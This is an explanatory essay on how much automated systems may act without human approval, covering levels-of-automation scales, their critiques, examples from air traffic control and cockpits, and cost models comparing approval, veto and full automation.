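# How Far Automation Should Be Allowed to Act on Its Own

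## What it means for automation to act rather than advise

*Flight to the Future* (1997), a US National Research Council study of air traffic control, defines automation as any device or system that does some or all of a job that a person used to do. Under this working definition, machines stop counting as automation once people forget the older way. People no longer think of a car's electric starter as automation, although it replaced a hand crank, but autopilots and cruise control still count. A machine may take over gathering information, making sense of it, choosing what to do, or doing it. A wrong recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it, but a machine that acts on its own can make a mistake without anyone reviewing it first, so engineers, regulators and operators have to settle how much a machine may do on its own.

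Software that helps an air traffic controller find two aircraft on converging paths can be designed in several ways. The most modest version flashes a warning, and the controller works out the rest. A more ambitious version computes a turn for one of the aircraft and displays it, and the controller radios the instruction if she agrees. With a data link (a digital message channel to the cockpit), the software could transmit the turn itself as soon as she presses a key. It could also transmit the turn after a countdown unless she cancels, or transmit it at once and post a note on her screen afterwards. The detection and the arithmetic may be identical in all these versions, but they differ in what happens after the computer has an answer and before the aircraft turns.

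Under *approval*, which engineers also call management by consent, the machine acts only after a person says yes. Under *veto*, or management by exception, the machine acts unless a person says no in time. The two can look alike on the screen, since both show a proposed turn and a button. But if the controller is busy with another aircraft and does nothing, the machine sends the turn only under veto.

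### A mechanical arm under the sea

The usual way of ranking such arrangements came out of undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms, and how the work changes as a computer does more of it. (A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls remotely.) Divers were on average about four times as fast as any remote or crewed machine, but deep diving was dangerous and expensive. Remote machines were safer but clumsier, and murky water or a failing link could leave the operator unable to see or unable to control the machine. No robot could do one-off jobs entirely by itself.

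The compromise was *supervisory control*, in which a person gives the computer a stretch of work, lets it control the machine for a short period, and watches and steps in when needed. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan had proposed the idea in 1967 for deep space, where signal delays make it hard to steer a machine directly. They modeled it on a human supervisor who plans the work of subordinates, teaches and monitors them, corrects them when they go wrong, and otherwise trusts them to go ahead.

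*Superman*, a 1979 report by Brooks and Sheridan that grew out of Thurston Brooks's master's thesis at MIT, describes a working system of this kind. One of its programs takes a nut off a bolt. The operator steers the arm to the nut by hand and starts the program. The computer closes the jaws, rotates the wrist half a turn and pulls away from the bolt. If the pull meets more than a set amount of force, the nut is still on its thread, so the arm moves back, lets go, returns to its first grip and tries again. Otherwise the nut is free and the loop ends. A companion program drops the nut in a box whose position the operator has recorded. The operator can store both programs under a single button. When they finish, the arm returns to where the operator left it and the computer gives up control.

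The computer measured the force and picked the next movement within a plan that the operator wrote in advance, so nobody approved each half-turn. The same system had a step mode for testing new programs, in which the arm carried out one command each time the operator pressed the button. The operator could therefore approve the same program once for the whole job or approve each command separately. Approvals differ in how much they cover, and a yes to "take the nut off" covers many movements that the person has not looked at individually.

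The operator could also interrupt the automation. A STOP button froze the arm until the operator chose what should happen next, and a red panic button cut the power. Pulling on the hand control gave the operator direct control of the arm. This is a *takeover*, in which a person resumes control from automation, either because the system prompts them to or on their own initiative.

In several of the manual modes, the operator moved the working arm by moving a second arm, whose position the working arm copied. The second arm stayed frozen while a program ran, so the two arms were usually in different poses when the operator took over. Copying the second arm's position immediately would have made the working arm jump. The software therefore kept the difference at first and then shrank it gradually, at a rate Brooks and Sheridan chose after experiments on how accurately and quickly people could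 steer during the correction. Until the difference was gone, the working arm did not exactly follow the operator's hand. The operator could speed up the correction but could not skip it.

Brooks and Sheridan found that supervisory control could improve on every manual method they tried except one, a copying arm that let the operator feel the resistance it met. Their laboratory tasks included removing nuts, turning valves and digging. They ran these trials with good visibility and no signal delay, conditions that favour manual control.

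### The ten levels

Engineers usually credit Sheridan and Verplank with the scale that grew out of this work. It has ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. The table paraphrases one of several wordings, which the National Research Council took in 1997 from a later publication by Sheridan, and applies each level to the converging aircraft.

| Level | What the computer does | With two converging aircraft |
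|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The person makes every decision and takes every action. | The controller spots the problem, picks a turn and radios it. |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions. | The screen lists every turn, climb or descent that would work. |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few. | The screen lists the best three. |
| 4 | Recommends one. | The screen shows one turn. |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves. | The turn goes out when the controller presses a key. |
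| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. | The turn goes out when a countdown ends. |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always tells the person. | The turn goes out and a notice appears. |
| 8 | Carries it out and tells the person only on request. | The turn goes out and the controller can look it up. |
| 9 | Carries it out and tells the person only if its program calls for that. | The turn goes out, and a notice appears only for, say, large turns. |
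| 10 | Chooses and acts without reference to the person. | The turn goes out and the controller has no part in it. |

The steps between levels differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4, the machine offers fewer and fewer options. At level 5 it still offers one, which the person can accept or refuse, but it now carries out the option once the person accepts. At level 6 it no longer waits for approval and goes ahead if the person says nothing. From level 7 upwards the person has no say before the machine acts, and the levels differ mostly in what the person finds out afterwards. The National Research Council read level 7 quite strictly, to mean that the operator learns what the automation has done but cannot influence the decision.

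A high level of automation is normal in many settings. The Council suggested that most people would happily run an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or above, but would want a babysitting robot at level 2 at most. A system can also move between levels. A pilot, for example, may give the aircraft's automation more or less to do from one manoeuvre to the next.

Some arrangements don't fit any level in the table. Software that only warns of a conflict does more than level 1 allows, but it falls short of level 2 because it offers no actions. The nut program is also hard to place. A person approves the start, as at level 5, but the computer then chooses among the branches without further approval, and the person can stop it at any moment, which none of the ten levels covers.

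The Council also drew on two other terms, from the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods. *Autonomy* is how much a system does after its first instruction without further input from the operator. *Authority* is the power to carry out functions that the operator cannot override. The undersea arm had a fair amount of autonomy, since it could work through a whole job after one button press, but very little authority, since the operator could end the run by tugging the hand control.

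### Four functions, each with its own level

The ten-level scale has no row for a warning, and more broadly it leaves out the work of gathering information. A machine can do all, some or none of the work of noticing that two aircraft will meet, regardless of who then chooses the turn. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) therefore put gathering and integrating information on a separate scale and kept the ten levels for choosing decisions and actions, which they fitted best. It also added a third scale, with only two settings, for carrying out the action. At levels 2 to 4, a controller who accepts a suggestion can either speak the instruction to the pilot or send it over the data link with one key press. From level 5 upwards, the controller no longer has the option of speaking the instruction, so the Council applied the third scale only to the lower levels.

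Two years later Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out the version that became standard. It has four functions:

- *Information acquisition* is sensing and recording data. Here it means radar and other sensors that supply each aircraft's position, height and speed.
- *Information analysis* is working out what the data imply, such as projecting two tracks forward and finding that they cross.
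- *Decision selection* (the paper's full name for it is decision and action selection) is choosing among possible actions: this aircraft, this turn.
- *Action implementation* is carrying out the chosen action, in this case getting the instruction to the aircraft.

The *level of automation* in this sense describes a single function, which can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have four different levels. In a radar room, acquisition may be almost fully automatic and much of the analysis automatic, while the controller makes every decision and carries it out by speaking into a microphone.

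The separation matters most between the last two functions, choosing an action and carrying it out, because the ten-level scale combines them. At higher levels the machine both chooses more and executes more, so the level alone doesn't distinguish a change in one from a change in the other. The 2000 model measures action implementation separately, as the share of the execution that the machine does, so a machine can be high on one function and low on the other.

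Warehouse software that tells a worker which shelf to go to next automates the decision almost fully, because the worker has no alternatives to weigh, but the worker still has to pick up the item. With an autopilot that holds a heading, the pilot chooses the heading and the machine does all the steering. A scale that adds choosing and executing together might place both systems near the middle, even though the software's bad choice takes effect only if a worker carries it out, while an autopilot working as designed will carry out the pilot's bad choice without further human action.

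Needing a person to carry out an action is different from needing their approval. The warehouse worker can balk at an absurd instruction, but nobody asks the worker to approve it. The controller who presses a key to send a turn instruction does almost none of the execution, but the instruction cannot go out without her. The phrase "the computer decides" therefore does not specify who must consent or who does the work.

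Even different versions of the original scale treat the point differently. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an entry in an oil-industry engineering encyclopedia, gives a revised list of eight steps. At the lowest of them the person does the whole task except for the actual operation, which a machine already performs. That list takes machine execution for granted from the start and ranks mainly who does the choosing, whereas level 1 in the Council's table leaves the person to do both. A bare statement that some system "operates at level 5" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which list the speaker has in mind and which function the number describes. (Researchers have other complaints about level scales as well.)

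Designers still work with the separate functions. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* breaks a job into its component tasks, then sets suitable levels of automation for the different stages, from acquiring information to implementing the action. *Designing by Degree* describes three ways researchers proposed to divide work between crew and machine for a naval uncrewed surface vessel. Two used a uniform style of delegation, and the third mixed levels across the stages of the decision cycle. The experts who evaluated them thought the mixed pattern best matched operational, regulatory and technical realities. They were judging designs rather than sea trials, but their view fits the idea that a single level of automation describes a whole vessel poorly.

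### What the person still knows

All of these schemes describe how work is divided between a person and automation. The field has two further terms for the person's state. *Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of what the system and its surroundings are doing and will do next. For the controller, it includes where each aircraft is, where it is heading and, once software can transmit turns, which aircraft have received instructions that she did not give. A person is *out of the loop* when she no longer follows the process closely enough to step in well, even if she is awake at her desk with a working cancel button.

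That possibility changed how researchers thought about intermediate levels of automation. Designers had traditionally assigned each task to either the person or the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes the later interest in intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved, in the hope of improving situation awareness and reducing out-of-the-loop problems. Parasuraman and colleagues similarly observed that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it, and can require them to coordinate with the machine. They therefore made the effect on human performance the primary test of any proposed level, ahead of the automation's reliability and the possible consequences of its decisions and actions.

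## Describing what a system may do without asking

A controller who starts work with a new conflict tool needs to know more than its level of automation for each function. She also needs to know what will make the tool send a turn to an aircraft, whether she can stop it, and what she can do if the turn was wrong. Designers can put all of this in a short written record:

1. Split the job into functions.
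2. Set a level of automation for each function.
3. For each action the machine can take, write down what starts it, who can stop it and for how long, what the person learns and when, and whether anyone can undo it.
4. Do the same for every other mode in which the system can run, including the modes it falls back to after a failure.

How finely to split the job is a matter of judgement. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022) treats a single function as performed either by hardware and software or by a person. On that view, a "partly automated" function is really several smaller functions, and splitting it further will show which of them the machine performs. At the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), where Kaliardos works, specialists may examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions when they review a new aircraft design. They don't use automation categories for this, because categories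 hide details that matter for safety.

Most descriptions can stop well short of that and give each function a level. *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) describes a scale for this built by a European air traffic research project. It covers the same four functions as the model of Parasuraman and colleagues, but with different numbers of levels. Above the lowest, unaided setting, the two information functions have five levels each, decision selection has six and action implementation has eight. The team based the levels partly on theory and partly on 26 examples of automation on the ground and in aircraft.

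One example was the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft that comes too close. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand, but Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot flies it. The system chooses the manoeuvre in both versions, so decision selection stays at level 4 of 6, while action implementation rises from level 2 of 8 to level 6. The crew still have to watch the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot if they think it necessary, but Save found that people outside the cockpit sometimes took the change to mean that the pilot no longer had a part in it. Readers can easily miss the crew's power to disconnect the autopilot if the record gives only a "6", so that power deserves its own entry.

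### Three versions of one tool

Suppose a control centre wants a tool for handling converging aircraft. The job is to detect the conflict, project the two paths, pick a turn for one aircraft and transmit it. The table compares three invented designs. Each score is the machine's share of the work, from 0 (the person does it all) to 3 (the machine does it all).

| Function | Adviser | Messenger | Countdown |
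|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 3: collects every aircraft's position, height and speed | 3: the same | 3: the same |
| Information analysis | 3: projects the paths and raises an alert | 3: the same | 2: projects the paths, but the controller enters planned climbs and descents |
| Decision selection | 3: works out one turn and shows no other | 0: the controller chooses the turn | 2: picks a turn from the directions the controller allows in her sector |
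| Action implementation | 0: the controller radios the turn | 3: writes and sends the message and logs the pilot's reply | 2: sends the message, and the controller deals with the reply |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The three designs would differ a great deal in use, even though averaging their scores would rate them as equally automated. If the Adviser picks a bad turn, nothing happens unless the controller reads it out. The Messenger doesn't pick turns, but a fault might send a good turn to the wrong aircraft. The Countdown can turn an aircraft while the controller is busy with something else.

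Under the Council's wording of the ten-level scale, the Adviser is at level 4 and the Countdown at level 6. The scale has no level for the Messenger, which carries out decisions without making any.

Even the full profile misses the most important difference. Only the Countdown acts without approval, yet it does less of the choosing than the Adviser and less of the sending than the Messenger. The scores measure shares of work, and giving or withholding consent is not a share of the work. The rest of the record has to cover it:

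| | Adviser | Messenger | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the action | The controller speaks | The controller enters a turn and presses "send" | The tool predicts that the aircraft will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, and 20 seconds go by |
| Who can stop it, and for how long | The controller, until she speaks | The controller, until she presses "send" | The controller, for 20 seconds |
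| What the controller learns | The proposed turn, before she acts | Whether the message arrived and what the pilot answered | The proposed turn and the time left, then a notice that the turn has gone out |

Undoing a turn works the same way in all three designs. The controller can radio a new instruction, but by then the aircraft may have started to turn, and its old path may no longer be clear. The pilot can also refuse the turn. With the Adviser and the Countdown, this refusal is an *error trap*, a point where a person can catch a wrong machine decision before it takes effect. The trap is weak because pilots see much less of the surrounding traffic than controllers do.

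The record should also name the conditions it applies to. Save compared conflict detection tools that raise alerts automatically with ones that check for conflicts only when the controller asks. The automatic tools gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the tools predicted paths less accurately and the automatic ones raised too many nuisance alerts, so the less automated ones worked better. These tools only inform the controller, but in a design like the Countdown, each nuisance alert would become an unnecessary turn unless she cancelled it.

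### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy

Picking a turn involves two jobs, thinking of possible turns and choosing one. Mica Endsley and David Kaber separated them in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Their taxonomy has four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. It assigns each function to the person, the computer or both, in ten named combinations. In the combination called batch processing, the person generates and selects the option, and the computer implements it. The Messenger works this way. It would also fit the lowest level of the original 1978 scale, at which the person does everything until handing the job to the computer to carry out. In later wordings of that level, including the Council's, the person carries out the job too, so the scale has no level for a machine that executes without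 advising.

Endsley and Kaber then had thirty people work on a simulated control task at different levels of automation. People did worse when they generated options jointly with the computer than when either did so alone. When the computer selected the option, workload fell and situation awareness rose, but performance improved only slightly. Automating option generation and automating selection therefore had different effects, at least in this one laboratory task, and a scale that combines them as "deciding" would have obscured the difference.

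The taxonomy is still not enough without the rest of the record, because "the computer selects and implements" describes both a machine that acts at once and one that allows twenty seconds for a veto.

### Objections to levels

Levels of automation remain popular. The car industry, Europe's aviation safety regulator and developers of AI agents all have their own scales. Many automation researchers are less keen on them.

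Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to using a single scale from human control to computer control, because it makes adding automation seem to require taking control away from the person. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, so that a system can be high on both. A surgical robot, for example, does a lot of automatic work and lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. The undersea arm would also score high on both. Shneiderman puts airbags and pacemakers high on automation and low on human control, because they leave no time for anyone to intervene, and piano playing low on automation and high on human control.

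This is a fair complaint about the upper half of the ten-level scale, where the person first approves actions, then can only veto them, and finally has no say. Shneiderman thinks the four-function model only refines the problem, because full automation still looks like the goal. That seems too harsh, since a designer can use a profile without aiming for high scores. His own grid also has no rule for measuring human control, so placing a system on it takes judgement. This makes the grid easier to use as a design aim than to classify an existing tool.

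A different group of critics thinks that levels ignore how people and machines depend on each other. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development, in a passage that Shneiderman quotes. The board's report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which discusses misconceptions about the idea of an autonomous system. Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on co-active design, a method in which designers decide what to automate by studying what the person and the machine need from each other.

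Suppose, for example, that a controller using the Countdown radios an aircraft clearance to descend but forgets to enter the descent. The tool will project the wrong path and may pick a dangerous turn. Its analysis score of 2 shows that the controller does part of the work, but not that a later automatic action depends on her doing it promptly.

In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) summarises Neelam Naikar's related point that levels describe who does what, but designers also need to know who *can* do what. This is a serious gap in a description of authority, and the entries on stopping and undoing fill only part of it. The critics do not agree on a replacement. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates or "co-active partners", and he names Johnson's work as an example of it.

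The objection with the most data behind it is that levels of automation don't predict much. Kaber opened this debate in a 2018 journal issue. According to EE World Online's summary of the issue, the criticisms he noted included that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and that they address the wrong design question. Kaber wanted to repair the approach with more detailed levels. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that after 65 years of imprecise predictions, researchers should consider giving up the approach.

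Jamieson and Skraaning criticized a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked the systems in each experiment by *degree of automation*, which counts both higher levels and later functions as more automation. As the degree rose, people and machines together did better in routine work, but people did worse when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Across those four, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was −0.82 in one, zero in two and 1 in the last. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, the correlation was zero. They suspected that the concept itself was faulty and that more data would not fix it.

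They also found practitioners who had tried levels of automation and dropped them. Several airlines wrote policies specifying which level pilots should use. The airlines then found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated, so they rewrote the policies to let pilots choose the combination. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes.

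### What the defenders keep

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the approach, which he helped to create. He argues that researchers can meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others. The simplification turns a profile into a single rank, called the degree of automation. Kaber says the elaboration has to account for the points where people's responses change abruptly from one level to the next.

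Ranking systems by degree of automation puts the Messenger above the Adviser, because executing comes after deciding, even though a person chooses every turn the Messenger sends. The ranking cannot place the Countdown above or below either one, because the Countdown scores higher on one function and lower on others. Degree of automation may still help predict how well people perform, but it is a poor guide to what a machine may do without approval.

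The dispute over prediction continued when Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and found no support for the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study did not show how people cope when the automation itself breaks down. A valve in the plant stuck, but the automation, a computer system that helped operators through test procedures, kept working. The study also did not measure routine performance, and its eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal an effect. The operators' own ratings did fit the predicted trade-off.

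These are good reasons to doubt the refutation, but evidence from real workplaces is still missing. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis had little of it, and they call the question open. Until someone settles it, designers of complex systems shouldn't use a level of automation to predict how operators will perform.

Levels of automation still have a more modest use in design. In Kaber's timeline of design methods, the 1999 taxonomy belongs at the concept stage, where designers list feasible ways to divide the work. More detailed levels and degree of automation still appear at the detailed design stage, but other methods, including co-active design, have replaced them by the time of testing. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* likewise keeps the level of autonomy as one of several design choices and sets it separately for each function. Thomas Sheridan,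 who co-wrote the 1978 scale, doubted in the same 2018 journal issue that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines. He expected designers to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

### Common mistakes

People often rate the whole product when they should rate its functions. Save attributes the belief that aircraft have more advanced automation than control rooms partly to this habit. Pilots carry out more actions, while controllers do more monitoring, planning and communicating, so cockpit automation more often replaces something a person visibly does. In Save's examples, though, the control-room tools had the more sophisticated information functions. Labels for whole aircraft also leave practical questions open. The FAA's plans for urban air taxis include a category called "human-over-the-loop", in which the system alerts the person when to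 act. Kaliardos could not tell from the definition whether that person may also step in without an alert.

Another mistake is to rate only normal operation. Kaliardos notes that each driving function in a car has a normal mode and a fallback mode, which doubles the number of entries even before accounting for weather or road type. The conflict tool also needs ratings for failures. If the data link fails, the Messenger's score for action implementation drops from 3 to 0 and the controller has to radio every turn, perhaps at her busiest moment. If the radar feed freezes, someone must already have decided whether the Countdown keeps counting on old positions.

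The most dangerous mistake is to count a veto that nobody could use in time. The Countdown gives the controller 20 seconds. Suppose she is speaking to another aircraft and needs 8 seconds to finish, 4 to notice the countdown and 10 to check that the turn is safe. That takes 22 seconds, so the turn goes out before she has decided. In that situation, the correct entry under "who can stop it" is "nobody", even though she has a cancel key.

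A person also can't use a veto she doesn't know about. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Pilots could switch to manual control, but Shneiderman writes that the designers believed the system could not fail. Boeing therefore left MCAS out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

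## Deciding whether a person must approve an action

If a controller may be too busy to use the Countdown's veto in time, its designer could make the tool wait for her approval instead. But approval takes up her time, and she may wave a bad turn through anyway. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues argued for limiting automation in cases like this. Their argument has five steps:

1. The world always produces conditions that the designer did not foresee.
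2. Some of the machine's decisions will therefore be wrong.
3. Where a wrong decision is costly, the organisation counts on a person to notice it and rescue the situation.
4. High automation weakens that person. She follows events less closely, checks the machine less often and gets less practice at the job.
5. So where errors are costly, designers should keep the automation of decisions and actions at a moderate level, or show that the harm in step 4 does not occur in their system.

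Of the ten levels of automation, level 5 is the highest at which nothing happens without a person's approval, so requiring approval is a natural limit to set.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. The National Research Council gave the example of a construction worker whose backhoe cut the power supply to New York's approach radar facility. The Council doubted that any analyst would have predicted this, let alone estimated its probability.

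Step 4 is more open to challenge, as the dispute over expert nuclear operators showed. Step 5 matters while the evidence is so unsettled, because it puts the burden of proof on the designer. That seems right for errors that could do serious harm, since the people harmed by a mistaken guess are mostly passengers and bystanders.

The Council had already reached a similar limit in 1998 with a shorter argument that does not need step 4. When software hands an aircraft over to the next controller, the consequences are predictable and fairly harmless. Sending an instruction to an aircraft has less certain consequences, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly. The Council concluded that designers should limit decisions with more uncertainty and risk to lower levels of automation.

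Parasuraman and colleagues made three exceptions. The first is for low-risk actions, where nobody would need to step in if the automation failed. The second is for actions too urgent for a person to step in on time, though emergencies raise problems of their own. The third is for fully automated systems in which nobody is expected to step in, so the automation can't weaken anyone's ability to do so. Designers can easily abuse this third exception. It doesn't apply when a company calls its system fully automatic but still names an employee who must take over when the software can't continue.

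The paper's recommendations are upper limits. Under a limit of "no higher than moderate," a designer can still choose less automation. The limit does not imply that a person's approval makes an action safe.

### Loading a new route

The paper illustrates the argument with a flight clearance, an air traffic controller's permission to fly a certain route or height. Airliners carry a flight management system, a computer that stores the route and can guide the aircraft along it. When a clearance with a new route arrives by data link, the stored route does not change until a pilot loads the new one.

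If software on the ground, rather than a controller, chose the route and sent it, the pilot is the first person to consider it. Loading the route is then the last chance to catch an error before the aircraft turns, and automating the loading as well would remove that chance.

US crews still load routes themselves. *Pilot Handbook U.S. Domestic Controller/Pilot Datalink Communication (CPDLC) Operations* (2026), published by the technology company L3Harris for the American data-link programme, sets out the routine. Both pilots read the message silently and separately, then agree on what it means. They press a LOAD button, check that the loaded route is acceptable and has no gaps, and only then accept. If no answer arrives before a timer runs out, the system notifies the controller. Route messages get extra time, and answering "standby" does not stop the timer. A slow crew therefore causes a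 delay and perhaps a radio call, but under the Countdown the turn goes out if the controller is too slow to respond.

The flight computer also does some checking, but mainly of format. NAV CANADA's *GOLD reroute procedures* (2026), guidance from Canada's air navigation company, warns that some flight computers will accept a waypoint whose coordinates do not match those stored under the same name in their database, so the aircraft flies towards the wrong place. It advises crews to check the loaded route on the map display, where they may spot the error.

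Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, tested whether typing in a route, which forces pilots to deal with every waypoint, helps them catch errors. Nine airline pilots flew simulated descents at MIT and received both good clearances and deliberately bad ones. In some runs they typed each clearance into the flight computer, and in others it loaded automatically. The pilots caught 64% of routing errors, such as a leg to the wrong approach point, with automatic loading and 42% with typing.

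The sample was too small to confirm the difference statistically, and the simulator's keypad differed from the one these pilots used at work, which may have made typing harder. An earlier MIT experiment with six pilots had suggested the opposite, but it changed the display and the degree of automation together, so nobody could separate their effects. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that manual work is itself a check. Hahn and Hansman had expected the number of times a pilot reviewed a clearance to matter most. They came to think that the kind of review mattered more, and that typing took attention away from judging whether the route made sense.

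The kind of error and the display mattered too. Pilots eventually caught 96% of the clearances that led into thunderstorms but only 55% of the routing errors. When the screen showed the new route over the weather radar picture, they caught every route into a storm at first sight. With text or voice, they caught only about half of these routes at first sight. An error trap therefore works best when the person can see what would make the action wrong. A pilot can see a storm on the radar, but she usually cannot see the traffic that led a controller or a computer to choose an odd-looking turn.

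### What approval saves and what it costs

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a quantitative method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method compares the two by expected value, the average result over many cases. It uses each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and harms of wrong ones, and how often failures occur.

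The same kind of reasoning works when the machine decides in any case and the designer only has to choose whether a person must say yes. It needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an action is wrong.
- *C* is the cost of a wrong action that takes effect.
- *d* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches.
- *f* is the share of right actions that she wrongly refuses.
- *M* is the cost of one such refusal.
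- *w* is the cost of reviewing one action.

If the machine acts alone, the average cost per action is *pC*. With approval it is

*p*(1 − *d*)*C* + (1 − *p*)*fM* + *w*

The first term covers the wrong actions that get past the reviewer, the second covers the right actions that she stops, and the third is her work. Approval pays when the errors it prevents, worth *pdC*, outweigh the other two terms. In other words, it pays when

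*d* > [(1 − *p*)*fM* + *w*] / *pC*

In an invented example, the machine is wrong once in 1,000 actions, and each wrong action costs 1,000,000. Each review costs 20, and the reviewer refuses one in every 100 right actions, which costs 500 each time.

| Arrangement | Average cost per action |
|---|---|
| The machine acts alone | 1,000 |
| Approval, and the reviewer catches 60% of wrong actions | about 425 |
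| Approval, and the reviewer catches 10% of wrong actions | about 925 |

Requiring approval is worthwhile even with the poor reviewer. Over 1,000 actions, reviews and needless refusals cost about 25,000 in total, while on average one action goes wrong and costs 1,000,000. Approval therefore saves money once *d*, the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, exceeds about 2.5%, or one in 40.

Suppose a wrong action costs only 10,000. If the machine acts alone, errors cost an average of 10 per action, while reviews and needless refusals still cost about 25. Requiring approval therefore costs more than it saves, even if the reviewer catches every error. This is an example of the low-risk exception. With the other figures unchanged, approval is worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than about 25,000 with a perfect reviewer, or about 42,000 with one who catches 60% of errors.

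In the formula, an error does no further harm once a person catches it. In practice, the controller who refuses a bad turn still has two converging aircraft and less time to separate them, so the true benefit of requiring approval is somewhat smaller.

The formula also multiplies the machine's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate, because harm requires both failures. Reliability engineers call this an AND gate, and the Council noted that parts joined this way are far more robust than parts where any single failure is enough to cause harm. But the product is correct only if *d* is estimated from the errors this machine makes. A controller may be good at spotting bad turns in general and still miss those caused by a faulty radar track, because her screen shows the same faulty track.

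Designers rarely know *p* well either. The Council urged great caution about figures such as a reliability of 0.997. Estimates so close to 1 tend to be highly uncertain, and nobody can list every way a system might fail. Human and software reliability are especially hard to estimate.

One remedy the Council described comes from a 1981 nuclear safety study. Its analysts did not know the true rates of human error, so they ran the calculation with assumed rates, then repeated it with those rates multiplied by different factors. This showed where human error made a big difference and where it did not.

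In the illustration, approval is worthwhile if *d* is above 2.5%, so a rough guess at the reviewer's skill is enough. If the machine were instead wrong only once in 10,000 actions, *d* would have to be above 25%, and a rough guess would no longer be enough.

Expected value may also be the wrong criterion. Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed others, and a designer might reasonably want one of them if a single wrong action could kill hundreds of people.

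### When silence counts as consent

So far the calculation has left out the harm from waiting. Suppose each second of delay adds 10 to the total, perhaps because the two aircraft keep converging, and the reviewer takes a minute on average to answer. Approval then adds an average of 600 per action. Even with the reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the total is about 1,025, slightly more than the 1,000 for letting the machine act alone.

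A veto limits the delay, but the person now has to notice the proposal and finish checking it before the time runs out. Call the chance that she manages this *n*. She then catches only *nd* of the wrong actions. If she spends effort only on the proposals she gets to, her needless refusals and her work shrink in the same proportion, and the average cost is

*p*(1 − *nd*)*C* + *n*[(1 − *p*)*fM* + *w*] + the cost of the countdown

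If waiting added no cost, a veto would save a fraction *n* of what approval saves, where *n* is the share of checks the controller finishes in time. A veto can therefore beat a worthwhile approval step only by saving time. A 20-second countdown adds 200 to the total cost. If the controller finishes half of her checks in that time, the total is about 912, which is lower than with either approval or immediate action. If she finishes fewer than about 35%, the countdown is worse than letting the machine act at once, because it costs more than her vetoes save.

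The controller can meet the 50% requirement on average and still not finish checking most of the wrong proposals. Suppose half of the proposals come in quiet periods, when she finishes 90% of her checks, and half come in busy periods, when she finishes 10%. Her average is 50%. But if nine out of ten wrong proposals come in the busy periods, she finishes checking only 18% of the wrong ones, and the total cost rises to about 1,100. The right *n* for catching errors is the one that applies when errors occur. A longer countdown would raise it but would delay every action more.

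Hurrying probably lowers *d* as well, so the veto formula should not use a catch rate from unhurried reviews.

Someone with a veto also has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this in a proposed form of air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. This is looser than a countdown on each action, but it also lets events go ahead unless a person objects. Four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher talked through an invented incident in which an aircraft loses its radio and stops reporting its height just after starting a climb, while a stream of rush-hour traffic approaches its path.

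One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft would leave the controllers guessing what the ones behind would do. A general warning to the pilots would not help much, since nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The controllers finally decided against any active role because they thought the incoming pilots would see the aircraft better on their own displays.

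A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify the disruption, but one who waits for the evidence may have no time left to act on it. Dekker and Woods called this a double bind. The exercise, in which six people discussed a static picture, cannot show how often this would happen in real traffic. But it had no hard time limit, so the difficulty was not simply a lack of time.

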